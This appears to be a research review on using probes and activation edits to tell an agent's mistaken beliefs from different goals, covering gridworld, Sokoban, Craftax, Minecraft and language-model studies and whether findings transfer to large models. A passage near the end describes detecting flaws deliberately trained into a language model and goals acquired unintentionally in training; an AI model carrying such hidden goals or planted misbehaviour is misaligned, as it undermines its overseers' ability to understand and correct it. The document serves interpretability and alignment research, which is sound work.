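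These failures date from 2025 models, and language models have improved a great deal since. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on six games, including BabyAI. It describes what the agent sees in sentences, such as "a wall 5 steps ahead", and keeps the last 16 observations in the prompt. Each episode scores 100 if the agent completes its instruction and 0 if it doesn't. According to the BALROG website, each model plays five kinds of BabyAI task 25 times. GPT-4o scored 78% in the original results, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. Models of that time had particular trouble putting one object next to another.

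The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published BabyAI scores. The closest recent evidence is from *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four of BALROG's BabyAI tasks with a limit of 64 actions. Sonnet 4.6 still failed some of them. A tool that warned it about invalid actions made little difference, probably because it rarely attempted any. It did substantially better, and finished faster, when it could query a separate program for where an object was or might be, or request a map of the grid.

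This suggests that the model's main difficulty was keeping track of the room rather than understanding the instruction. The program supplied a record of what the agent had already seen and an estimate of where unseen objects might be. Kumar and colleagues separated the effects of the two in two other text games and found that the estimate helped beyond what the record alone did, but they didn't repeat that comparison in BabyAI.

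The form of the observation can affect a model's success more than the maze does. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B on mazes built on MiniGrid. In the main test, the models saw images of the whole maze without text describing its current state, and solved only 6 of 150 episodes. In a preliminary test on 15 other mazes, the three models together solved 27 of 45 episodes when a text description accompanied the image, and 5 of 45 without one. Explaining how the keys and other mechanisms worked didn't help (25 solved), and asking for the whole sequence of moves at once reduced the number to 11.

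Some mazes in the main test had a gate that opened when the agent used a switch elsewhere, and the models had to discover this themselves. They solved none of the 105 episodes with a switch, although the agent stood on a working switch in 38 of them. An observer who saw only the agent's path might conclude that it wasn't trying to reach the goal. Guruprasad and colleagues attribute the failures to not discovering what the switch does, though they acknowledge that the way they drew the switch may have contributed. The models did better with keys and doors, which are more familiar, and opened 15 doors across all the episodes.

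Newer models have done far better on other grid puzzles. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a July 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 13 of 14 levels of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player rearranges the rules. ARC-AGI-3 is harder in that its interactive puzzles come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the goal itself. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%.

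By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves between requests. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that also preserves its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

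These puzzles are not partly hidden mazes, so the scores don't show how the same models would do in Arghal and colleagues' abandoned test. But the scores are a reason not to assume that failures from 2025 reflect a lasting limit of language models. If an open-weight model can now explore a partly hidden grid reliably, researchers could probe for the goal's location when the goal is no longer in view or in the prompt and the model has to remember it.

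## Telling a mistaken belief from a different goal

Suppose a language model in one of Arghal and colleagues' mazes is at a fork with the goal on its right, and it goes left. An observer who saw only this move could not tell why. The model may mistakenly believe the goal is on the left. It may want something else that is on the left, such as a key. Or it may know where the goal is and want to reach it, but go the wrong way anyway.

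### Judging moves against the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues tested whether mistaken beliefs explained the model's wrong moves by checking whether those moves would have been right on a map decoded from its activations. They decoded this map at each step, just before the model began to reason, and placed the agent and the goal in the cells that the probe rated most likely to contain them. They then calculated the best moves on the decoded map and on the true grid. They define recovery as the share of truly suboptimal moves that were optimal on the decoded map.

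| Grid | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But in the table, the moves fit the true grid better than the decoded map at every size. An appendix gives the reverse of recovery, which is the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the true grid. It was 86.6% for 7 × 7 grids and 61.1% for 15 × 15 grids. Out of every 100 moves on the smallest grids, about 9 were therefore right only on the true grid, and about 1 was right only on the decoded map. On the largest grids, there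 were about 13 of each.

If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should have followed that map wherever it differed from the true grid. The probe may have decoded the model's representation of the grid incorrectly. The model may also have corrected that representation while reasoning, since the true grid was still in its prompt.

Some recovery would occur by chance, especially in sparse grids. These offer more optimal moves than mazes do, so a wrong move is more likely to be optimal on any map that slightly misplaces the agent or the goal. Recovery was 88.4% in the sparsest grids where the model made any mistakes, and 37.4% in mazes without loops, where it made the most mistakes.

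Arghal and colleagues also tried keeping the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal. They found that more moves then counted as optimal than on the true grid, and suggest that the model plans over several plausible states. However, adding candidates makes any move more likely to count. Suppose a move counts if it is optimal for at least one candidate, and has an independent 50% chance of being optimal for each. Then 50% of random moves would count with one candidate, 87.5% with three and about 97% with five.

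The paper reports no baseline with random candidates. A fair baseline would displace the agent and the goal by the same distances as the probe's errors, but in random directions. If recovery stayed near 57.9%, the decoded map would explain no more of the wrong moves than chance does.

### Splitting regret into two parts

Researchers call the third explanation, acting against one's own knowledge, the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a model that repeatedly chose between options with unknown rewards. Its written reasoning identified the right option in 89% of cases, but the model often chose a different one.

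*STOCKTAKE* (2026) tests language models on long decision tasks. To measure how much performance they lose by not acting on what they know, it compares them with a reference policy that has no access to information hidden from them. Comparing them with an all-knowing policy would count their ignorance as a failure to act on what they knew.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, make the same separation for a gridworld. The October 2026 paper shares several authors with Arghal and colleagues' study. Let *q*(*s*) be the probability that the agent's belief gives to state *s*, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value to the agent of the state that action *a* leads to from *s*. If the agent knows the state, the regret of action *a* is the value it gives up by not choosing the best action *b*:

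regret(*s*, *a*) = max_b *Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

If it is unsure of the state, its expected regret is the average over its belief, written E:

Δ = E[max_b *Q*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*)]

An agent that doesn't know the state has to pick one action for all the states it considers possible. The best it can do is max_b E[*Q*(*s*, *b*)]. Adding and subtracting this amount splits the regret into two parts, Δ = *R* + *I*:

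*R* = max_b E[*Q*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*I* = E[max_b *Q*(*s*, *b*)] − max_b E[*Q*(*s*, *b*)]

*R* is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its belief. *I* is the value of perfect state information, the average gain from learning the state before choosing an action. Neither can be negative.

For example, suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to state A and 0.4 to state B. Going left is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while going right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The agent goes right.

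- An agent that knew the state would always get 1. Going right gets 0.4 on average, so Δ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
- The best single action is left, which gets 0.6 on average, so *R* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- Learning the state first would raise the best average from 0.6 to 1, so *I* = 0.4.

If the agent had gone left, *R* would have been 0 and all of its 0.4 regret would have come from not knowing the state.

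The belief-action gap identifies only one of the three explanations for a wrong turn. Suppose the true state is A, so the goal is on the left, and the agent is certain of its belief but goes right:

| Explanation | Agent believes | Agent wants | *R* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | B | The goal | 0 | 0 |
| Different goal | A | Something on the right | 0 | 0 |
| Acting against its knowledge | A | The goal | 1 | 0 |

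Distinguishing the first two requires comparing the agent's belief with the true grid, and its values with the goal it was given.

### The key-and-door experiment

Okcu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B again, in a single 9 × 9 layout where the model had to collect a key and open a door to reach the goal. The agent can enter 39 cells, and there are 142 possible states when counting whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, but no history. They recorded 200 episodes with 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately.

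To estimate the model's belief, the researchers trained separate probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. For each state, they multiplied the three predicted probabilities, then rescaled the products so that those for valid states added up to 1.

To estimate its values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does. They gave each state the value *g*(*s*) = θ · φ(*s*), where φ(*s*) is the model's average activations in that state and θ is a vector of weights. With *Q*(*s*, *a*) as the value of the next state, they chose θ so that the softmax of the four moves' values best predicted which move the model made. The method is "one-step" because it compares only the states that the agent can reach in one move. The results were:

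| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

The last two columns cover 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data. In these states, the position probe's accuracy fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after, and its accuracy to within one step fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent with its belief without making that belief more precise.

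However, a vaguer belief can reduce *R* by itself. In the two-state example, an agent that gives A a probability of 0.9 and goes right has an *R* of 0.8 and an *I* of 0.1. If its belief weakens to 0.6 and it still goes right, *R* falls to 0.2 and *I* rises to 0.4, although its values haven't changed. Total regret also falls, from 0.9 to 0.6. The table shows the same pattern.

Okcu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,465 decisions where every probe's top answer was correct, and *R* still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. But in these cases too, the probes' predictions were more spread out after reasoning. Replacing the decoded belief with the true state would remove this problem, because *I* would then be 0 and any change in *R* could come only from the model's moves or its estimated values.

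Another weakness is that the estimated values predicted the model's moves poorly. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Always guessing the most common move might do better, since the moves before reasoning were very unevenly distributed. Poor predictions make many moves seem to go against the estimated values, which raises *R*. So *R* may have fallen after reasoning partly because the values fitted the moves better.

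The intended goal might even predict the model's moves better than the inferred values do. In a related analysis of 95 episodes, Okcu and colleagues checked the model's preferred move at many points during its reasoning and found that it was optimal 76.7% of the time.

As a control, they fitted the same kind of value function to optimal moves instead of the model's own. In a separate test with four rooms, this raised the value function's accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They conclude that the activations contain a clearer ranking of states than the model's behaviour shows. But the layout in the main experiment was fixed, so if the activations encode the agent's position, the key and the door, fitting can produce the ranking from that information even if the model never ranks the states itself.

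### Knowing better and moving wrongly

Some evidence of acting against knowledge does not depend on estimated values. Okcu and colleagues chose three decisions in which the model tried to walk into a wall, and asked it separately whether that direction was blocked. It correctly answered yes each time. However, three chosen examples are limited evidence, and the model may not have identified that the direction was blocked until the question prompted it to.

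They also asked the model six questions at successive points in its reasoning, about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed from optimal to suboptimal 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers stayed correct. The questions did not cover the rest of the maze, so even in those cases the model may have been mistaken about which path led to the goal.

Another experiment combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made for the grid in the prompt. Written reasoning can therefore outweigh the grid, which is an assumption behind one explanation for why Arghal and colleagues' single-layer patches failed. This result also makes "belief" harder to define. If the prompt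 contains the right grid but the reasoning describes another one, a wrong move could count as a mistaken belief or as acting against knowledge, depending on whether the reasoning or the grid in the prompt is treated as the model's belief.

### When the payoffs are known

Researchers don't have to infer an agent's values if the task specifies what each outcome is worth. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of moves. The researchers used a linear probe to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's activations, then calculated which action would have the higher expected payoff if that estimate were right.

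That action would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the rest. The gap was smaller in newer models.

Sobotka and colleagues define a belief as the most accurate linear estimate available when the model chooses, and stress that the model need not use it. A probe trained on the raw history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well, because the strategy is close to a count of past moves. The comparison therefore shows that the model had better information than its play reflected, but not that it formed a belief and then ignored it. More direct evidence comes from asking the models, whose stated estimates of the opponent's strategy would also have supported better play.

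Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. When A was the better action, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, the model gave B a much lower probability. When the researchers swapped the labels, the model still favoured whichever action was labelled A. An observer who didn't know the payoffs might have concluded that the model preferred the outcomes of A.

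One-step inverse reinforcement learning could make the same mistake, because it attributes every preference between moves to the states those moves lead to. GPT-OSS-20B seems to have had a similar bias in the key-and-door grid. Before any reasoning, it gave an average probability of 0.66 to the move it eventually made when that move was to the right, but only 0.14 when it was up or down.

### Different goals, same choices

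Values that predict an agent's every move perfectly may still not match its goal. Rawat and Rust (2026) give a simple example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an agent chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*). A reward of log π(*a* | *s*) for each action explains its behaviour perfectly, whatever that behaviour is. This reward makes every mistake look like a different goal, so an agent that usually walks into a wall by mistake would appear to want to.

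Less artificial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Take any function *h* of the state and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows, where γ is the discount factor:

new reward = old reward + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

Over a long sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except for the first:

[γ*h*(*s*₁) − *h*(*s*₀)] + γ[γ*h*(*s*₂) − *h*(*s*₁)] + … = −*h*(*s*₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, so it can't affect which actions are best. For example, if *h* is 1 when the agent has the key and 0 otherwise, the new reward gives the agent a bonus for picking up the key and a penalty for carrying it afterwards, without changing its best actions.

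*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that if the rewards for individual actions can vary freely, an agent's policy in one environment is compatible with any value function. Okcu and colleagues' method narrows the possibilities by assuming that an action matters only through the state it leads to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged. Even knowing every optimal action isn't enough to distinguish between rewards that make the same actions optimal.

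Changing the environment reduces this ambiguity. In the key-and-door grid, an agent that wants the key for its own sake and an agent that wants only the goal would both begin by fetching the key. If the door is removed, only the first agent has a reason to make a detour for the key. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that if two rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task, they can differ only by a constant. Far fewer tasks may be enough. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that two environments can determine the reward up to a constant if their rules for moving between states differ enough. Okcu and colleagues' main experiment uses a single layout, so it can't provide this kind of evidence.

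Behaviour leaves an agent's beliefs uncertain too, as in Bellot and colleagues' example of the medical system. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by studying people whose goals are obvious. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming they wanted to win. A language model's goal is also uncertain, so probes are useful as a source of evidence about its beliefs other than its choices.

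In MiniGrid, researchers could combine probes with changes to the environment. They could estimate how strongly a model favors moves toward the key and the goal square in one set of layouts, then move the walls, door, key and goal square. If those estimates and the beliefs decoded in the new layouts predicted the model's moves there better than the goal in its prompt did, that would be evidence that the model had a different goal.

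## Whether the findings hold for larger agents

Even strong evidence of this kind would cover only one model in one small grid. The agents that people most want to understand are far larger and act in settings where nobody can list every state. A few studies have used probes and edits in games and simulations richer than MiniGrid in at least one respect. Their results differ enough to show which parts of the approach are fragile.

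### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Edits worked best in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues' agent pushes four boxes on an 8 × 8 board, and its network has three layers. Linear probes could predict the agent's own path, as well as whether it would later push a box off a given square and in which direction.

To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers changed them. They took the probe's vector of weights *w*ₖ for one answer, such as "left" or "never", and added it to the network's state *g* at a chosen square:

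*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In another 200, it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Bush and colleagues added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar length:

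| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random vectors varied widely, but on average the probe vectors did better in every layer.

In another test, the agent had to stand still for five steps before it could act. Nothing on the board changed during that time, so a probe trained on the observation could not have improved. But the probes trained on the network's state predicted the agent's later moves better and better, so the network must have been refining its plan.

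These edits changed the agent's route but not its goal. The agent still put every box on a marked square, and because every Sokoban level has the same aim, it had no other goal to switch to.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the same kind of plan without probes. They inspected by hand all 96 channels of another network of the same design. Each channel is a map of the board, and in 59 of them a high value at a square meant that the agent or a box would later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 channels outside this group cut it by only 10.5%.

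Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. For box movements, this worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for vectors taken from probes. For the agent's own movements, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

The 20.7% and the 98.8% in the table above come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. The channels for the agent's movements affect its choice only when it isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted moves whether or not the agent was pushing a box, while Bush and colleagues edited the agent's route as it walked to the boxes.

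### A Craftax agent with no goal to edit

*Searching for Goals* (2025) describes an attempt to find and change an agent's goals in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, earning rewards for a long series of achievements. The agent was a transformer with about five million parameters, trained for a billion steps. It received symbolic observations and remembered some of its past ones.

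The researchers trained linear probes to predict which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. A player's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

The conclusion that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals is stronger than the evidence supports. A tie with the observation baseline doesn't rule out a goal representation, and the steering could have failed because the probes found the wrong directions, as they partly did in Sokoban.

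Changing the network's weights worked much better. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps each with a new reward, for example only for killing cows. They then took the weights that had changed most and copied them into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy did.

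The number of changed weights is small partly because the researchers penalised the absolute size of the changes during the extra training. A penalty of the form λ Σ |*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ⁰|, where *w*ᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight *i*, tends to concentrate the changes in a few weights. The experiment therefore shows that a small change is enough to redirect the agent, but not that those weights stored a goal beforehand.

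The researchers favour the modest interpretation that the new weights strengthen reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow. They found no shared set of weights that they could direct towards any goal they chose.

A smaller experiment had a similar outcome. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, two agents share a 9 × 7 grid with three corridors, and each has a private destination at the end of one corridor. They collide if both enter the same corridor at once. A linear probe on one agent's state predicted the other's corridor no better than chance at the start, with a macro F1 of 0.344, but its score rose to 0.903 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's vector to the state slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next actions but did not change its route. Only vectors for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector.

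The write-up gives no observation baseline for this experiment. After five steps in such a small grid, the other agent may already be in its corridor or next to it, so the probe may have needed only that agent's current position. The failed edit would then be unsurprising.

### Subgoals inferred from behaviour

A language model learns from text written by people whose aims it has to infer. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google, December 2025) sets up a small version of this problem in a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. In each recording, an expert visits six coloured cells in a set order by the shortest routes. The eight colours form four fixed pairs, and visiting one pair in order counts as a subgoal, so each recording contains three subgoals. A transformer learns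 to predict the expert's next move without any label for the task or the subgoal.

A linear probe could identify the current subgoal about 50% of the time. Guessing would score 25%, which is a low baseline here because the order of subgoals is partly predictable. There were 16 training tasks, four starting with each subgoal, and only two others could follow any subgoal. If the tasks are equally common and the subgoals take about equally long, an observer who knew these rules but ignored the expert's moves would be right 25% of the time during the first subgoal and 50% during the other two, or about 42% overall.

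The expert's moves reveal more. Because the researchers know exactly how the expert chooses its moves, they could calculate the best possible guess with Bayes' rule:

*P*(subgoal | moves) ∝ *P*(subgoal) × ∏ₜ *P*(moveₜ | positionₜ, subgoal)

The paper doesn't compare the probe with this ideal observer, so it's hard to tell whether 50% means the network infers the subgoal badly or a linear probe misses part of what the network has inferred.

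The edits in this study give clearer results. For each subgoal *g*, the researchers trained a matrix *U*ᵍ that changes the residual stream *e* at one layer:

*e* → *e* + *U*ᵍ*e*

They trained these matrices on labelled recordings without changing the transformer's own weights. By switching matrices at the right times, they could make the model complete a task with six subgoals, in which every transition between subgoals was new to it. The model often succeeded this way, whereas without the matrices it would complete the task only about once in a million attempts.

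Probes did well from the middle of the network onwards, but the matrices used to edit the network worked best in the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves. If so, an edit near the end would come too late to change the whole sequence.

They also trained a second network to discover the edits without subgoal labels, and tested its edits on a simulated four-legged robot. Inserting an edit associated with a colour partway through an episode raised the robot's success at reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours the robot had never visited in that order, success rose from 10% to 24%. The edits therefore influenced where the robot went but did not reliably determine it.

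### Older studies of mazes and Minecraft

Two earlier studies are still useful because their agents had to recognise objects in images. In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a maze network with 3.5 million parameters. They tested it in 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner where the network had learned to find cheese. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A model that used three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, was right 82.4% of the time.

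Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. Cheese that is close in a straight line therefore seems to attract the agent even when walls make the route long. The results were mostly similar in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in other regions.

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, an agent with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft from the screen image. VPT first learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from rewards for progress towards making a diamond pickaxe. It usually begins by chopping down a tree. Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and held it there with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death,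 which takes around 20 punches.

They call this goal misgeneralization, but it looks more like a mistaken belief. The agent may have been looking for wood, as usual, and mistaken the villager for a tree trunk. Probing whether VPT's activations encode the villager as a tree would help settle the question.

They also set individual outputs of VPT's attention heads to zero, one at a time, for every frame of a 15-second recording. This took about 2.5 million edits, one for each of 8,192 outputs in each of 300 frames. The edits changed the probability of attacking only when VPT was uncertain whether to attack. The same effect could help explain why patching one layer never changed the move of Arghal and colleagues' language model, which was almost certain of its move by the time it answered.

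### Where the edits came from

The studies used different kinds of edits, which explains much of the disagreement between them:

| Setting | Source of the edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | Probe | Usually changed the whole route |
| Sokoban (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Channels identified by hand | Usually changed the next move, less often for the agent's own movements |
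| Three corridors | Probe | Hardly any |
| Craftax | Probe | No new goal |
| Craftax | Weights from a retrained copy | As much new reward as the copy earned |
| Coloured cells | Matrix trained for each subgoal | Completed a longer, unfamiliar task |
| Maze (Mini and colleagues) | Activations set by hand | Partly redirected the agent |

Vectors from probes worked in Sokoban, where the network stores its plan square by square and each probe was for a move on a particular square. Vectors from probes for something more abstract, such as a destination or an achievement, failed.

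Edits that involved further training were more successful, but they are weaker evidence about what the network contained beforehand, because training can add something new. This is less of a worry in the coloured-cell study, because its matrices have a limited form and leave the original network unchanged. Testing the same kind of matrix on a network with random weights would show how much the edit's training can achieve by itself.

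### The argument for transfer

In a comment on Bloom and Bailey's 2023 post about MemoryDT, Charlie Steiner wondered whether such a toy model was interesting for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and asked what would change in less toy-like models. Bloom replied that the disagreement depends on whether small models follow the same rules as large ones, whether studying them helps researchers understand those rules, and whether that understanding is valuable. Bloom expected insights from MemoryDT to transfer because it has more than a million parameters and resembles a language model in its architecture and training.

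Steiner guessed that editing features directly might work the same way in larger models. Bloom was less sure, because features in a larger model might overlap or might not correspond to single directions, and saw this as a reason to understand simple models well first. The Craftax results support this caution. The Craftax agent had only five million parameters, so such edits can fail even in fairly small models.

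The case for transfer can be set out in four steps:

1. Small gridworld transformers have the same basic architecture as large language models.
2. Both learn by predicting the next item in recorded sequences.
3. In a gridworld, researchers can check a method's answers against the truth.
4. What they learn there should therefore hold for large language models.

The claim about architecture is true of MemoryDT and the coloured-cell model, but not of the Sokoban and maze networks, which gave some of the clearest results. Unlike a transformer's residual stream, these networks' activations are laid out like the board or the maze, so a researcher knows where to edit them to change the plan for one square.

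A follow-up to the three-corridor experiment applied the same method to agents that play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Their network compresses the whole 5 × 5 kitchen into 64 numbers. Adding the vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the edit could not specify where the dish was or who was holding it.

Although the training objective is shared, language models learn from far more varied data, and most go on to further training with rewards or human feedback. Smaller differences in training matter too. The coloured-cell model learned to predict the next observation as well as the next action, and when the researchers gave observations very little weight, some models failed to learn usable subgoals. They suspect that this is peculiar to their environment, which is a reason not to generalise from one set-up.

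Checking against the simulator's true state is the strongest part of the argument, but it can only confirm facts such as where the ball is. Researchers still have to use edits and behaviour to infer what the network is pursuing.

Researchers can now also test a method directly on a large model by training a flaw into it and checking whether the method helps find it. Because they know what they planted, the test doesn't rely on transfer from small models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave, those with this tool did better than those without it. A planted flaw may still be easier to find than a goal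 that a model picks up by accident in ordinary training.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that similar networks with similar training develop similar representations. The evidence for this within a single task is mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more Sokoban networks. Jucys and colleagues, who had only one version of VPT, compare their work to a "behavioral biology lab with a single rat". They point out that networks that differ only in their random starting weights can perform alike on familiar tasks but behave differently in unfamiliar situations. If networks that similar can behave differently, a finding in a gridworld agent is weak evidence of how a language model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

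### What small worlds leave out

MiniGrid's symbolic input specifies each object's type, so an agent can't mistake one type for another. A probe may decode the target's position from such an agent, but this tells us little about whether a robot would recognise its target. This limitation matters less for language models because their input is also symbolic, although they often have to work out from a long text what a task involves.

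Agents in these environments are also usually given their goals in an instruction or a prompt. People who worry about advanced AI are often more concerned about goals that a system acquires in training without anyone specifying them. Of the agents in this section, the maze network comes closest to having such a goal, since it learned to go to a corner without being told to. The coloured-cell model also infers subgoals that nobody stated, but these are the recorded expert's subgoals, and Kobayashi and colleagues describe what the model learns as a belief about another agent's goals. That belief becomes something like the model's own goal only when the model acts on it.

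In MemoryDT's task, success depends on a single turn, so the agent needs to remember little more than one fact. In longer tasks, it is harder to tell where a goal is stored. VPT takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, but its memory covers only about six seconds. It may infer its progress from the screen, much as the Craftax agent's observations often show what to do next. VPT still needs its memory, since it barely managed to chop a single log when Jucys and colleagues reset that memory at every frame. Part of the information that guides such an agent may be outside the network, in the tools it has already made.

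Pretrained models also bring associations from their earlier training, like the one Arghal and colleagues suspected when their language model collected useless keys. Such associations can make an agent's goal hard to identify, as happened with VPT. At the start of one episode, Jucys and colleagues gave it enough logs to make a crafting table, but it picked them up, dropped them and went to chop down a tree. This did not happen again for more than 500 episodes, so a few trials would have given a misleading picture of what the agent was trying to do.

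These associations could also be useful. *Searching for Goals* suggests that a language model may be easier to redirect than the Craftax agent, because a model trained on vast amounts of text may already have learned about almost any goal a researcher would want to give it.

### Methods, warnings and facts

How well the gridworld results transfer depends on what people want to take from them.

The general method carries over fairly well to larger agents. Researchers have decoded a candidate goal, compared the result with baselines and edited the activations in networks that range from about a million parameters to 20 billion. But where and how to edit has to be tested again for each new agent, because probe vectors changed plans in Sokoban and failed in Craftax. These tests also take more computing time in larger agents. One episode of VPT takes about 15 minutes of processor time, and its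 random choices mean that a researcher may need hundreds of episodes to see whether an edit has changed its behaviour.

Warnings about methods carry over best to larger agents, because one clear example is enough to show that a mistake is possible. The Sokoban studies show that a probe can predict a plan accurately while giving weight to activations that don't control it. That mistake doesn't depend on the network being small, and it may be easier to make in a large model, where a probe can use many more activations. But studies of small networks can't show how often the mistake will occur in larger ones.

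Findings about representations transfer least to larger agents. MemoryDT has a single direction for its cue object, and the Sokoban networks store plans as a map, but a language model may not represent its target or its plans in the same way. Such findings are better treated as hypotheses to test on the larger model. Kobayashi and colleagues cite some support for their result about the middle layers from two studies of language models, which found that the first half of the network has the most influence on predictions of later words.

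Researchers may have previously mistaken a quirk of one model for a general fact about neural networks. Much of the early research on the inside of these networks used InceptionV1, an image model. One of the best-known examples was a single neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Examples like this helped persuade many researchers that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this was largely caused by flaws in InceptionV1's architecture. Cammarata reports that in a network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

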